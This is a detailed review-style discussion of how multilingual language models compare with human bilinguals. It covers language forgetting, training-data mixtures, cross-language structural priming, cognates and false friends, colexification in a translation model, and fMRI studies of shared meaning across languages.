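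Models forget a language because each training step adjusts the parameters to the current text, and standard training does not protect the parameters used for a language that is no longer in the data. The closest human parallel is the adopted children, who also lost all contact with their L1. Longer early exposure seems to protect people, but Koga and colleagues found that the speech models trained longest on English lost the most when they switched to another language alone. This may be because they had learned more English before the switch. The models that switched early were still poor at English sounds, and got better at them while training on the other language.

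In practice, developers usually add languages without removing any. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* with models of 3 billion parameters. Some models began with English alone, some with English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and some with every language at once. Each time new languages were added, the models got worse at the earlier ones and then largely recovered. All of the models ended up with about the same error in the languages added last. Models that had started with English ended up better at it, which the researchers attribute to the larger amount of English they were trained on.

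### Priming one language's grammar with another's

A model that has become poor at a language may still retain some of what it learned, and structural priming can help detect this. In people, structural priming is the tendency to reuse sentence structures they have just heard. After "the nun gives a book to the sailor", they are more likely to describe another scene as "the cook shows a hat to the boxer" than as "the cook shows the boxer a hat". Dutch has the same two structures. If a Dutch sentence affects which one a bilingual then uses in English, some knowledge of grammar must be shared or connected between the two languages, since most of the words are different.

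With a model, researchers compare probabilities. If *A* and *B* are the two English versions and *p* is the Dutch sentence before them (the prime), the model's preference for *A* is

$$P_N(A \mid p) = \frac{P(A \mid p)}{P(A \mid p) + P(B \mid p)}$$

Suppose *A* is three times as probable as *B* after a Dutch sentence with *A*'s structure, and equally probable after one with the alternative structure. The preference for *A* is 0.75 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the priming effect is 0.25.

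Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this measure on 16 models of 124 million parameters in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*. They paired English with Dutch, Spanish, Polish and Greek, and trained models in both orders for each pair. Every model was trained only on its L1 for the first half of training. In the second half, "sequential" models switched entirely to the L2, while "simultaneous" models were trained on equal amounts of both. Three quarters of the simultaneous models' training text was therefore in the L1, which makes them more like late learners who keep using their L1 than like people who grew up with two languages.

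In a simultaneous model that learned English and then Dutch, stable priming appeared within 600 steps of the first Dutch text, after about 4.9 million Dutch tokens. The model showed none before that, so the effect depended on learning both languages.

#### Order or English

In experiments with people, priming is generally stronger from L1 to L2 than from L2 to L1. But the participants are often students who learned English second, so the stronger direction is usually also the one into English. For example, researchers have found priming from Korean to English but not from English to Korean in people whose L2 was English. Either the order of learning or something about English could explain this.

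Arnett and colleagues could separate these explanations because half of their models had English as the L1. Their main comparison primed from L1 to L2. In the simultaneous models, the effect was significant for every set of sentences when English was the target. When English was the prime, it was significant for Greek and for one of two Dutch constructions, but not for Spanish or the other Dutch construction. Order therefore can't explain the whole difference. Arnett and colleagues suggest that word order matters more in English than in languages such as Polish and Greek, which rely more on word endings.

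Stray English in the other languages' training text could also have strengthened priming into English. The models that started with Dutch were already improving in English before their English training began, presumably because the Dutch text contained some English.

The sequential models showed catastrophic forgetting of their L1. L1 sentences still primed the L2 in all the Dutch and Spanish models and in the one that learned English before Polish, though less strongly than in simultaneous models. Like the adopted girls' responses to Chinese tones, this suggests that some knowledge of a language can remain after most of the ability to use it is lost. The Greek models showed no such priming. Greek is less similar to English than Dutch or Spanish is, but it also has its own alphabet and forms the passive with verb endings, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference matters.

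### Starting English later

In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 15 first languages, from German to Japanese, and added English as the L2 at one of four points during 64,000 training steps. Training on the L1 continued alongside English, so models that started English later also trained on less of it. The table assumes that half of the text was English once both languages were present.

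| English begins at step | English as a share of all training | L1 as a share of all training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 16,000 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 75% |
| 48,000 | 12.5% | 87.5% |

The researchers tested whether each bilingual model preferred the grammatical sentence in 67,000 English pairs, and compared its answers with those of a model trained only on English. They counted gains (pairs that only the bilingual model got right) separately from losses (pairs that only the English-only model got right). If a bilingual model gains 4 answers in 100 and loses 6, its score falls by 2 percentage points, although the first language may have affected 10 answers.

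Models lost more correct answers when their first language's syntax was less similar to that of English, and this pattern became more consistent the later English training began. The correlation between syntactic distance and losses grew in size from 0.37 (not significant) to 0.74. The overall number of losses is harder to interpret because the English model was trained on two to eight times as much English as the bilingual ones. The correlations avoid this problem because all 15 models with the same starting point were trained on the same amount. Constantinescu and colleagues, who also trained models on a range of first languages, found no clear pattern on the same test. In their experiment, starting with the programming language Java helped English grammar more than starting with most human languages did.

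To increase the influence of the L1, Issam and colleagues put a translation of the grammatical sentence before each English pair. Averaged over the 15 languages, this increased gains by 6.9 percentage points and losses by 7.6 when English had begun at step 0, and gains by 7.6 points and losses by 10.6 when English had begun at step 48,000. They conclude that a dominant L1 interferes more, while weaker English limits how much the L1 can help. The evidence for this limit is thin, because gains peaked when English began at step 16,000 and then fell by less than 0.2 points.

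Unlike the primes Arnett and colleagues used, these are translations, so they share the English sentence's meaning as well as its structure. When Issam and colleagues instead used a different sentence of the same grammatical type, it was barely more effective than an unrelated one. Their results are therefore better evidence about the combined influence of meaning and structure than about structure alone.

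The researchers also trained models on the same unequal amounts of English and the L1, but mixed the two languages from the first step. Translations changed fewer of these models' answers, and in particular turned fewer right answers into wrong ones. So the order of training has an effect apart from the amount of each language, although starting English late also concentrates it into a shorter period.

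Issam and colleagues had also removed sentences that mixed languages, about 48 million from the Indonesian text alone. They still found stronger priming into English than out of it, which makes stray English a less likely explanation for Arnett and colleagues' result. But the tests for English and for the other languages came from different collections, so the comparison is not exact.

### How a second language changes English concepts

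An L2 can also affect a language that the model has already learned or is learning at the same time. *Double Trouble* examines this with 40 models of 310 million parameters, some trained only on English and others on English plus one of eight other languages. Training for the bilingual models alternated between equal blocks of the two languages, so neither came first or had a larger share.

Separately trained models don't use the same coordinates for the same meanings. The researchers therefore rotated one model's representations to match another's as closely as possible on 3,000 common words. They then checked where 1,000 other concepts lay along 50 contrasts, such as the one from "red" to "white". For contrast *i*, the disagreement between models *a* and *b* is

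$$D_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w \in C}\left|\,x_w^{a}\cdot u_i^{a} - x_w^{b}\cdot u_i^{b}\,\right|$$

where *C* is the set of concepts, $x_w$ is the representation of concept *w*, and $u_i$ is a direction of length one from one end of the contrast to the other. If "wedding dress" lies at 0.8 on the way to "white" in one model and at 0.5 in the other, it contributes 0.3 to the average.

Two English-only models also disagree if they start from different random parameters, so the researchers subtracted the average disagreement between such models. The table gives the median remaining disagreement across the eight languages.

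| What the two models had in common | Same English documents | Different English documents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total amount of training | 0.53 | 0.32 |

When both models had trained on the same amount of English, some disagreement remained. When the total amount of training was the same instead, the bilingual model had trained on only half as much English, and the disagreement was about two to three times as large. The amount of English therefore probably matters, but it can't be the only cause. The bilingual model's training was twice as long in the first comparison, which could have contributed to the remaining disagreement.

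On average, the disagreement was largest in the middle layers, where other researchers have found the most sharing between languages. Sharing a representation may allow one language to change another's concepts. But the researchers did only one training run for each bilingual combination and did not test whether the changes affect what the models write.

### What a training share corresponds to

A language's share of a model's training text most closely resembles its share of a person's lifetime exposure to language. Both shares help predict which language will be dominant, but dominance also depends on how well the person or model learns from that exposure. Harrasse and colleagues' models, for example, performed worse in Arabic partly because the tokenizer broke up Arabic words.

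A language's share of the training data depends on both how much text it has and how much text the other languages have. Foroutan and colleagues separated the effects of these amounts in models with 1.1 billion parameters. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, adding English meant removing text in other languages, and performance in those languages began to fall once English exceeded about 40%. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, English could reach 60% with little effect on performance in those languages. The decline in the first case therefore seems to have come from the loss of text in the other languages, not the presence of English. A person's time is limited like the fixed total, so more time speaking English usually means less time speaking Greek.

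A language's share of the training data does not correspond to the order in which a person learned two languages. Issam and colleagues' models behaved differently when they had the same language shares but different training schedules, and Swallow's late training on Japanese affected its middle layers more than would be expected from the small share of Japanese in its data. A model trained on a shuffled mix that is 90% English is more like a person who grew up with several languages and mostly used English than like an English speaker who later learned French.

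A language's share of the training data also doesn't correspond to the age at which a person starts learning a language. Even a model's training step is a poor substitute for age, because it measures how much the model has learned and doesn't reflect anything like brain maturation. In Constantinescu and colleagues' experiments, starting a second language late did no harm until the researchers made the model less able to change.

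## Models tested with tasks from bilingual research

Even if a model's training schedule resembles a learner's exposure to two languages, the model may not handle words as a bilingual person does. To test this, researchers give models the kinds of words and sentences that psychologists use with bilinguals, and check whether the same words are easy or hard for both. They need a substitute for response time as a measure of difficulty, because a language model does about the same amount of computation for every token.

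### Surprisal in place of reading time

For reading, the usual substitute is surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is. If a model gives the word *w* a probability *P* after some context, its surprisal in bits is

$$S(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$$

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/16 has 4 bits. People tend to read words with higher surprisal more slowly. John Hale proposed this connection in 2001, and Roger Levy developed it in 2008.

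Surprisal is a reasonable substitute when an experiment tests how well a sentence prepares readers for a word, but it suits interlingual homographs less well. A model calculates the probability of "room" from the preceding words, before it has processed "room" itself. In BIA+, the meanings "part of a house" and "cream" start competing only when the reader sees the letters, so surprisal at that word can't measure this competition. The competition might still affect the surprisal of the next few words if the wrong meaning led the model to expect the wrong continuation.

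### Four vocabularies for Dutch and English

In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) used surprisal to look for the effects of cognates and false friends. They trained four small GPT-2-style models, making two passes through 300 million tokens of Dutch followed by 100 million tokens of English for each, to imitate a Dutch speaker who learned English late.

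The models differed in how they represented words spelled alike in Dutch and English. The researchers listed 2,806 cognates and loanwords, such as "winter", and 511 false friends, such as "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch. A shared word had a single embedding (the learned input vector for its token) trained on text in both languages, while a separate word had one embedding for Dutch sentences and another for English ones. All four models shared names and punctuation across the languages.

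The test sentences came from two experiments with Dutch speakers whose second language was English. In each of 22 pairs of English sentences, one sentence contained a cognate such as "winter" and the other an ordinary word such as "prison". Bultena, Dijkstra and van Hell reported in 2014 that people read the cognates faster. In each of 32 pairs of Dutch sentences, one sentence contained a false friend such as "brand" and the other a word such as "kogel" ("bullet"). In a 2025 master's thesis, Merit Huisman found no reliable difference in reading time between the false friends and the other words.

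| Words with a shared embedding | Cognates compared with ordinary words | False friends compared with ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| All words spelled alike | lower surprisal | lower surprisal |
| Cognates and loanwords only | lower surprisal | no reliable difference |
| False friends only | no reliable difference | lower surprisal |
| Neither | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
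| *Human readers* | *faster* | *no reliable difference* |

Only the model that shared cognates and loanwords but not false friends matched the readers.

### Why the match explains little

Škrjanec and colleagues accept that this model describes the human pattern without explaining it, because they had specified which words were cognates. A Dutch learner of English has to discover without such a list that "winter" means the same in both languages and "brand" doesn't. If the human pattern had emerged without the list, that would have been evidence that reading two languages is enough to produce it. Most earlier simulations needed no list because they gave words spelled the same in both languages a single embedding. This made false friends easier than ordinary words for the model, but they were not easier for the human readers.

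The models showed an advantage exactly where words shared an embedding, so the four vocabularies produced all four combinations of advantage and no advantage. One model would therefore have matched the readers whichever combination they had shown. The only pattern that no model produced was interference from false friends, which some experiments with bilingual readers have found. Huisman's nonsignificant result is also weak evidence that Dutch readers experience no such interference.

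Škrjanec and colleagues consider the matching vocabulary broadly consistent with BIA+, which also gives a homograph two entries. But in BIA+ the letters of "brand" activate both entries, whereas the matching model's tokenizer had already selected the Dutch entry based on the language of the sentence. The model's input didn't indicate that an English word had the same spelling, so the model could hardly have shown an effect.

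The cognate advantage does emerge without a list. Winther and colleagues found it in 2021 in recurrent networks, an older design, provided that training began with the first language and used mostly text in that language. The advantage may have nothing to do with meaning, because a shared embedding is trained on both languages, which in effect makes the word more frequent. Once Škrjanec and colleagues accounted for each word's frequency in both languages, neither cognates nor false friends had a significant advantage. This supports the cumulative frequency hypothesis, which attributes the cognate advantage in people to encountering the word more often. However, the statistics can't fully separate the effect of word type from that of frequency in the other language, because the ordinary words never occurred in that language.

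The researchers also compared each word's internal states in Dutch and English sentences. The states were similar when both languages shared one embedding for the word, whether or not it had the same meaning in both. They were less similar for cognates with a separate embedding in each language. These small models therefore connected the languages mainly through shared word forms, so they are a poor test of whether a shared concept makes cognates easier.

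### Cognates and false friends in large models

Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, tested five existing models with seven or eight billion parameters on English words paired with Spanish, French or German words. The task, given after eight solved examples, was to decide whether the two words had the same meaning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

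| Model | Cognates | Homographs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.4 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.6 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.2 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 83 | 55.1 |
| BLOOMZ-7B | 21.9 | 90 |

BLOOMZ answered "different" to almost everything, so its 90% doesn't reflect knowledge of the words. Mistral and the two Llama-3 models recognised 65 to 72% of translations that look different. They tended to answer "same" when words looked alike, and did so more often the closer the resemblance. The study counts pairs such as English "blank" and Spanish "blanco" ("target") as homographs, although most psychologists would require identical spelling. The two Llama-3 models got 24 to 40% of these near matches right, depending on the language, but at most 6% of the pairs with identical spelling.

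Accuracy is a questionable substitute for response time here. Bilinguals in homograph experiments usually know both meanings, and researchers infer competition from the delay before a correct answer. A model's wrong answer could come from competition, but also from a lack of knowledge or a tendency to answer "same" for similar strings. When the spellings are identical, the prompt contains the same string twice, and the model must infer that the question concerns two languages. The probability of the right answer would have been a closer substitute, because it can show a small disadvantage even when the model answers correctly. Tanwar and colleagues also did not give the same tasks to people.

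In another task, the models chose between two definitions of a word. For Spanish "embarazada" ("pregnant"), the wrong definition described embarrassment. The models averaged between 48 and 65% correct, and guessing would again give 50%. Averaging the detailed results gives about 56% for cognates, 58% for translations that look different and 56% for homographs. The paper's summary gives figures near 70% for all three, which can't be right if no model averaged above 65%. Either way, cognates had no advantage. Tanwar and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to link spelling to meaning, but the format may have been part of the difficulty. Llama-2 chose the right definition of English words only about 20% of the time, well below chance, and it probably knows more English than that score suggests.

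Finally, they put a word from one language into a sentence in another and asked Llama-3.1 what it meant, as in "She bought a colorful 'balón' for her child". They counted it as a successful correction if the model took "balón", the Spanish word for "ball", to mean "balloon". This is a strange standard, since "ball" also fits the sentence. The difference between the two language directions is more informative. Llama-3.1 gave the meaning that suited the sentence for about 70% of foreign words in English sentences, but for only 34% of English words in foreign sentences. It tended toward the English meaning in both cases, much as BIA+ predicts that the more familiar language will have more influence.

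Putting words in sentences doesn't necessarily help models interpret false friends. *Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 705 test items in four language pairs, including the false friend "pagi", which means "morning" in Indonesian and "stingray" in Tagalog. The models had to choose which of two sentences made more sense, or judge whether a word was used correctly. Several scored above 90% on cognates, but most scored close to chance on false friends. In the yes-or-no task, a model that always answered "yes" would show the same contrast, because cognates are always used correctly and false friends only about half the time. Like Tanwar and colleagues' first task, this task requires a judgement about words, and a model that fails it might still use "pagi" correctly when writing Indonesian.

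### Overlap between tokens

People see that "soup" and Spanish "sopa" share some letters, so in BIA+ "soup" also activates "sopa" to some degree. A language model receives tokens rather than letters. If "soup" and "sopa" are each a single token, their input vectors need not be any more similar than those of "soup" and "invoice", unless training has made them so. If the tokenizer splits both words and they share a piece, that piece has the same input vector in both.

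Tanwar and colleagues measured this overlap with the Jaccard index. The averages were 0.22 to 0.30 for cognates, 0.32 to 0.40 for homographs and below 0.03 for other translations. Because the homographs had more overlap than the cognates, models may have been especially likely to answer "same" for them. A different tokenizer could produce a different overlap for the same words. Capitalization also affects overlap. German "Arm" and English "arm" are usually different tokens, although a reader would hardly notice the difference. Škrjanec and colleagues avoided accidental overlap by making every test word a single token, but then a word's form was either entirely shared or not shared at all.

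### Newer models

The models in these tests of false friends date from 2024 or earlier. Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026), in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, tested more recent ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on a related problem. They translated 100 English words with many meanings into nine languages and asked each model for five meanings of each translation. For example, "tie" can be translated into French as "cravate", which means a necktie, but a model may also list "to fasten", a meaning of the English word.

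Another model checked the answers against dictionaries and rejected about 23% of those from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 41% for Llama-3.1-8B. In a follow-up check, English dictionaries supported about 70% of the rejected meanings, so most of the errors probably came from English. But many words don't have five meanings, so the instructions forced the models to invent some. The checking model also agreed with native speakers only 77% of the time.

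Newer models still carry English meanings into other languages, though less often. "Cravate" and "tie" look nothing alike, so this isn't a test of homographs, and the effect must come from the words' related meanings. It remains unclear whether the strongest models of 2026 would still fail on a homograph like "gift", which means "poison" in German.

### One word for two concepts

Some languages use the same word for "bark" and "skin", or for "eat" and "drink". Linguists call this colexification. In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, Mathewson (2026) asks whether NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, reflects colexification. Mathewson examined the encoder, the part of the model that represents the source text, in a version with 600 million parameters. The study used 101 basic concepts in 135 languages.

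The vector for concept *c* in language *l* was roughly a sum:

$$e_{c,l} = \bar{e} + \mu_c + \lambda_l + \epsilon_{c,l}$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the overall average, $\mu_c$ depends on the concept, $\lambda_l$ depends on the language and $\epsilon_{c,l}$ is the remainder. For words without a sentence, concepts accounted for 44.7% of the variation between vectors, languages for 25.7% and the remainder for 29.6%. This agrees with the evidence from Dumas and colleagues that Llama-2 stores meaning and language separately.

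Of the 5,050 pairs of concepts, 201 share a word in at least three language families, and 3,258 share a word in none. The average similarity within a language was 0.37 for the pairs that often share a word and 0.29 for those that never do. The difference was nearly the same when Mathewson counted only languages with different words for the two concepts. So NLLB-200 places "bark" and "skin" fairly close together even in languages that have a separate word for each.

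Mathewson suggests that the model has learned which concepts human languages tend to combine. A simpler possibility is that languages combine concepts that are already alike, in which case a model trained on English alone would also place bark near skin. The relationship was stronger for pairs within the same category, such as two animals (a rank correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.13 for all pairs), which makes this less likely to be the full explanation. But finding out what the other languages add would require a comparison with a model trained on one language.

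The connection to theories of bilingual memory is looser. The 40 languages with the most resources lay closer to the average of all languages than the other 95 did, and Mathewson compares this to the stronger links between words and concepts in a well-practised language under the Revised Hierarchical Model. The difference may just as well come from noisier vectors for languages with little training text. It also does not test the Revised Hierarchical Model's distinctive claim that people reach the meaning of words in a weaker language through a stronger one.

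Mathewson likens the integrated lexicon in BIA+ to NLLB-200's shared encoder, and the task and decision system to the token that sets the decoder's output language. Meta's engineers built both features into NLLB-200, so their presence doesn't confirm a prediction of BIA+. The encoder also receives a label for the source language, whereas a reader in BIA+ has to work out the language from the word.

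The encoder results are relevant to de Groot's distributed feature model. Words for people and nature were the most similar across languages, while verbs and especially pronouns were less similar. This is closer to her prediction about concrete words than Peng and Søgaard's finding that abstract concepts aligned better. However, the word list contains few abstract nouns, so it mostly compares concrete nouns with other kinds of words.

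All these comparisons use vector similarity in place of response time. That substitution would be valid only if people moved more quickly between words that are closer together in the model. Mathewson did not compare the distances with any human responses.

### A model with a time course

Some models of bilinguals take longer on some words than others. *Modeling Bilingual Naming Performance Through Laterally-Connected SOMs* (Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues, 2026) extends BiLex, a small network with one map of meanings and separate maps of English and Spanish word sounds. When the network names a picture, activity spreads between the maps and settles over many steps, as nearby units excite one another and all units inhibit one another. The network answers once its confidence is high enough, and gives no answer if it reaches the step limit first.

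The number of steps is a more natural substitute for naming time than surprisal, because hard words can take more steps. But Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the network with people on accuracy and types of error, and they chose the 400-step limit to fit the human results. Only one group, 12 people who had learned Spanish first and English early, was large enough for statistical tests.

| | Spanish (learned first) | English (learned second) |
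|---|---|---|
| People | 62.9% correct | 74.7% correct |
| Network | 68.3% correct | 55.0% correct |

Prabhakaran and colleagues stress that the difference in Spanish was not significant. But the network's stronger language did not match the people's. English seems to have become the people's dominant language, while the network, which started learning English later, remained better at Spanish.

### Tests still missing

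No published study appears to have tested whether language models show the difference between translation directions that Kroll and Stewart reported, or priming between individual words and their translations. The closest experiments use whole sentences. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) repeats human experiments on structural priming, using sentence probabilities in place of people's choices. Issam and colleagues put translations before English sentences but scored the models only on grammar.

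A test that compares the probability of the correct translation in each direction would need to correct for how much of each language the model was trained on. A model trained mostly on Dutch gives Dutch words higher probabilities in almost any task, so it would seem to translate better into Dutch even without a direct link between words. Researchers could correct for this by also having the model supply each word from a description, as Potter and colleagues did with pictures. They could then group the words by category, as Kroll and Stewart did, and see whether this disrupts translation in only one direction.

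Masked priming is harder to reproduce in a model because "花" stays in the prompt, where the model can attend to it at every layer while predicting "flower". If "花" made "flower" more probable, the result would therefore be more like that of Wang and colleagues' verb experiment, in which the students had time to translate.

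## Brain recordings in two languages and their fit to multilingual models

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in the brain, which rises in a region a few seconds after neurons there become more active. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks a few millimetres wide, and records a value for each one every two or three seconds.

The simplest way to look for a shared store of meanings is to compare which brain regions become active in each language. *Intraoperative Brain Mapping in Multilingual Patients*, a review, describes a 1999 experiment in which eight fluent English-Spanish bilinguals made decisions about the meanings of words. The same parts of the frontal and temporal lobes became active in both languages, and a direct comparison found no difference. The review adds that such studies have produced widely different results, probably because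 their methods vary. Overlap is also weak evidence of shared meaning, since a region may be equally active for unrelated words such as "flower" and "invoice".

### Training on one language and testing on the other

Decoding uses the pattern of activity across many voxels rather than the overall amount. Researchers train a classifier to tell two words apart in one language, then test it on the translations of those words. Suppose "horse" produces activities of 3 and 1 in two voxels, and "duck" produces 1 and 3. The classifier learns that "horse" makes the first voxel more active than the second. If Dutch "paard" ("horse") produces 5 and 4, and "eend" ("duck") produces 4 and 5, the classifier gets both right, even though the Dutch words produce more activity overall.

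*Brain-based translation* (Correia, Formisano and colleagues, 2014) tested ten native Dutch speakers with good English. The participants heard "bull", "duck", "horse" and "shark" in some blocks and the Dutch equivalents in others, and pressed a button whenever they heard a word that did not name an animal. Three speakers had recorded the words, and each animal came up 24 times per language. The amount of activity did not differ reliably between any two animals anywhere in the brain. The researchers then trained classifiers on small spheres of voxels throughout the cortex.

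Classifiers trained and tested in the same language could tell the animals apart in many brain regions. When they were trained in one language and tested in the other, their accuracy was reliably above the 50% expected from guessing in only a few regions, including the left angular gyrus, parts of the right temporal lobe, visual areas on both sides and the front of the left temporal lobe (the left anterior temporal lobe). The anterior temporal lobe is of interest because people with semantic dementia, which damages it, gradually lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean. Training on Dutch and testing on English worked about as well as the reverse.

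The translations sounded very different, so sound cannot explain the result, but silent translation could. The words came 13.5 seconds apart on average, long enough to think of "paard" after hearing "horse", and the brain potentials Thierry and Wu recorded suggest that bilinguals translate without noticing. The classifiers may also have relied on something simpler than the concept of each animal. They could separate "shark" from "duck" in both languages just by detecting that one of them is dangerous.

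Other experiments suggest that the result depends on the task. Van de Putte, De Baene and colleagues (2018), in *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations*, had Dutch-French bilinguals name pictures, read words and listen to words. In each task, the researchers could use brain activity for a word such as "lune" ("moon") to identify its Dutch equivalent, "maan", but the regions they could use differed between tasks. If all three tasks drew on one store of meanings in one place, the same region should have appeared each time, unless the recordings were too noisy to show it. Picture naming is the least informative task because participants saw the same moon in both languages, so the match could have come from visual areas recognising it.

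*Neurocognitive mechanisms supporting the generalization of concepts across languages* identifies how deeply people process a word as a key factor in whether patterns for meaning carry over between languages. During shallow processing, classifiers could still decode a word's category within each language. The priming in Wang and colleagues' verb experiment likewise depended on attention to meaning. Even people who grow up with two languages may not represent concepts in the same way in both. *Sign and Speech Share Partially Overlapping Conceptual Representations* tested hearing people who had learned a sign language and a spoken one early in life, using nine kinds of fruit, animals and transport, and found that their representations of these concepts in the two languages only partly overlapped.

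### Maps of meaning in bilingual readers

Encoding works in the opposite direction, from language to brain activity. Researchers describe each moment of a story with a list of numbers, which can be the latents of a language model, and use them to predict the activity of each voxel:

$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_k w_{vk}\,x_k(t-d)$$

Here $x_k$ is one of the numbers, $d$ is the delay of the blood response, and the weight $w_{vk}$ is how strongly voxel $v$ responds to $x_k$. Most researchers find the weights by ridge regression, which penalises large weights because a fit with so many numbers could otherwise match noise. They then predict activity for a part of the story left out of the fitting, and score the prediction by its correlation with the recorded activity.

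Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) applied this approach within individual bilinguals. Six native Chinese speakers fluent in English read the same stories in both languages, for more than two hours in all. Their maps of meaning were largely shared between the languages, with finer, systematic differences in how the brain represented the same meaning.

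Mathewson describes two such differences: a shift that applies to a language as a whole, and a rotation of the voxels' tuning that depends on the kind of meaning. With a rotation, for example, a voxel might have weights of 0.8 for places and 0.6 for numbers in English, but 0.6 and 0.8 in Chinese. The cosine between the two sets of weights is 0.96, so the tuning is nearly the same, but the voxel would respond more to places when the person reads English and more to numbers in Chinese.

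Mathewson compares the shift to the language part of the vectors in NLLB-200, and the rotation to the remainder. The comparison is loose because the remainder contains noise as well as any systematic differences, and a shift in the brain could come from reading characters instead of letters, or from the extra effort of reading a second language. The bilingual maps are closer to the partial overlap in de Groot's distributed feature model.

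Two languages could share a map at the scale of voxels and still use separate cells. *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study that recorded individual cells in bilinguals. Each language had its own pattern of cell activity, but the relations between word meanings were similar in both. In language-model terms, the geometry matched but the active units differed. The recordings came from the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory, and the cortex may be organised differently.

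### When one language fails

Recordings show where activity carries information, but not whether a person needs that region to use a language. Studies of brain surgery and brain damage can test this. In 1978, George Ojemann and Harry Whitaker reported on two bilingual patients who named pictures during surgery while a weak current disrupted one small area of cortex at a time. At some sites the current interfered with naming in both languages, and at others it affected only one language or affected one much more than the other.

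Sites where stimulation disrupts naming in only one language don't show that the two languages store meanings separately. A patient who can no longer name a cat in Spanish but can still name it in English must still recognise the cat. The current has therefore disrupted something specific to Spanish, such as the sound of the word or the route to it from the concept. Some of the differences between languages may also be due to chance, because surgeons have time to test each site only a few times. And a weaker language may fail more easily even if both depend on the same tissue.

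Evidence from strokes and brain disease is similarly hard to interpret. In 2001, Franco Fabbro described 20 speakers of Friulian and Italian with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Thirteen were about equally impaired in both languages, four were worse in their second language and three in their first. Those last three cases are the hardest to explain by prior weakness in one language alone, though we rarely know exactly how well a patient knew each language before the damage. Brain damage can also impair translation in one direction more than the other. This could be because the two directions use different routes, or because the patient has trouble producing words in one of the languages. Bilinguals with Alzheimer's disease typically stop recognising words in both languages at about the same time, which is easier to explain if the languages share much of their knowledge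 of meaning.

### Listeners with different native languages

Most comparisons with multilingual models use recordings from different people for each language. A public dataset contains fMRI scans of 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers who each listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their native language. Similarities between these groups can show what people have in common when they understand the same story, but not how one bilingual brain stores two languages. The recordings would look the same even if bilinguals had two entirely separate stores, each organised like a native speaker's.

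In *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined these recordings with three other datasets, for a total of 227 participants. They trained a decoder to convert brain activity into latents from the 20th layer of the 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOM. BLOOM then proposed next tokens, and the decoder kept the texts whose latents best matched the brain activity. BLOOM therefore supplied the wording and grammar, and the brain activity only determined which of its suggestions were kept.

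When a decoder trained on listeners of one language was tested on listeners of another, it produced texts closer to the story than random choices among BLOOM's suggestions were. This held in all six directions between English, Chinese and French. A decoder trained on the Chinese listeners was also tested on 97 native French speakers, who heard passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in French, and 79 of them also heard passages in English. For both languages, it ranked the right passage among 12 candidates better than an untrained network did.

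However, BLOOM's latents may already be similar for translations, so the model could supply part of the connection between languages. A second comparison avoids this by using only brain activity. For 24 sentences in each section of the story, Guo and colleagues measured how much brain activity differed between each pair of sentences. Pairs that produced very different activity in one language tended to do so in the others. The match was closer than in scrambled recordings that kept the signal's slow drift, so it didn't arise just because neighbouring sentences have similar brain states.

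The match was weakest in regions for sensation and movement and strongest in association cortex, which combines information from many sources. Across 400 regions, its strength had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a known gradient from sensory and motor cortex to association cortex. But this still compares different people. A smaller test on the six Chinese-English readers from the Gallant Lab study is more relevant to bilingualism. Decoding from each language to the other succeeded within these readers, although the problem with BLOOM's latents also applies to this test.

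### Predicting the brain without working like it

Zada also used the *Little Prince* recordings, predicting each group's brain activity from multilingual models and from a model trained only on that group's language. Two studies from 2026 used the same 112 people. Agreement among these studies therefore shows that a finding holds across different methods of analysis, but not that it would hold for other listeners or another story.

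Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, predicted activity in 400 cortical regions and 16 deeper ones, mainly from multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words. The model's latents predicted activity in much the same regions in all three languages, including temporal and frontal language areas. Three BERT models, each trained on one language, gave a similar overlap. The correlations between predicted and measured activity were small. The highest network average was 0.038, in the default mode network, a group of association regions involved in following stories. This accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in the signal, though much of that variation is noise that no model could predict.

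Scores were highest in the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound. The researchers aligned each word's latent with the moment the listener heard the word, so the aligned latents also carry information about how fast the narrator spoke. Some of the predictive success may therefore have nothing to do with meaning.

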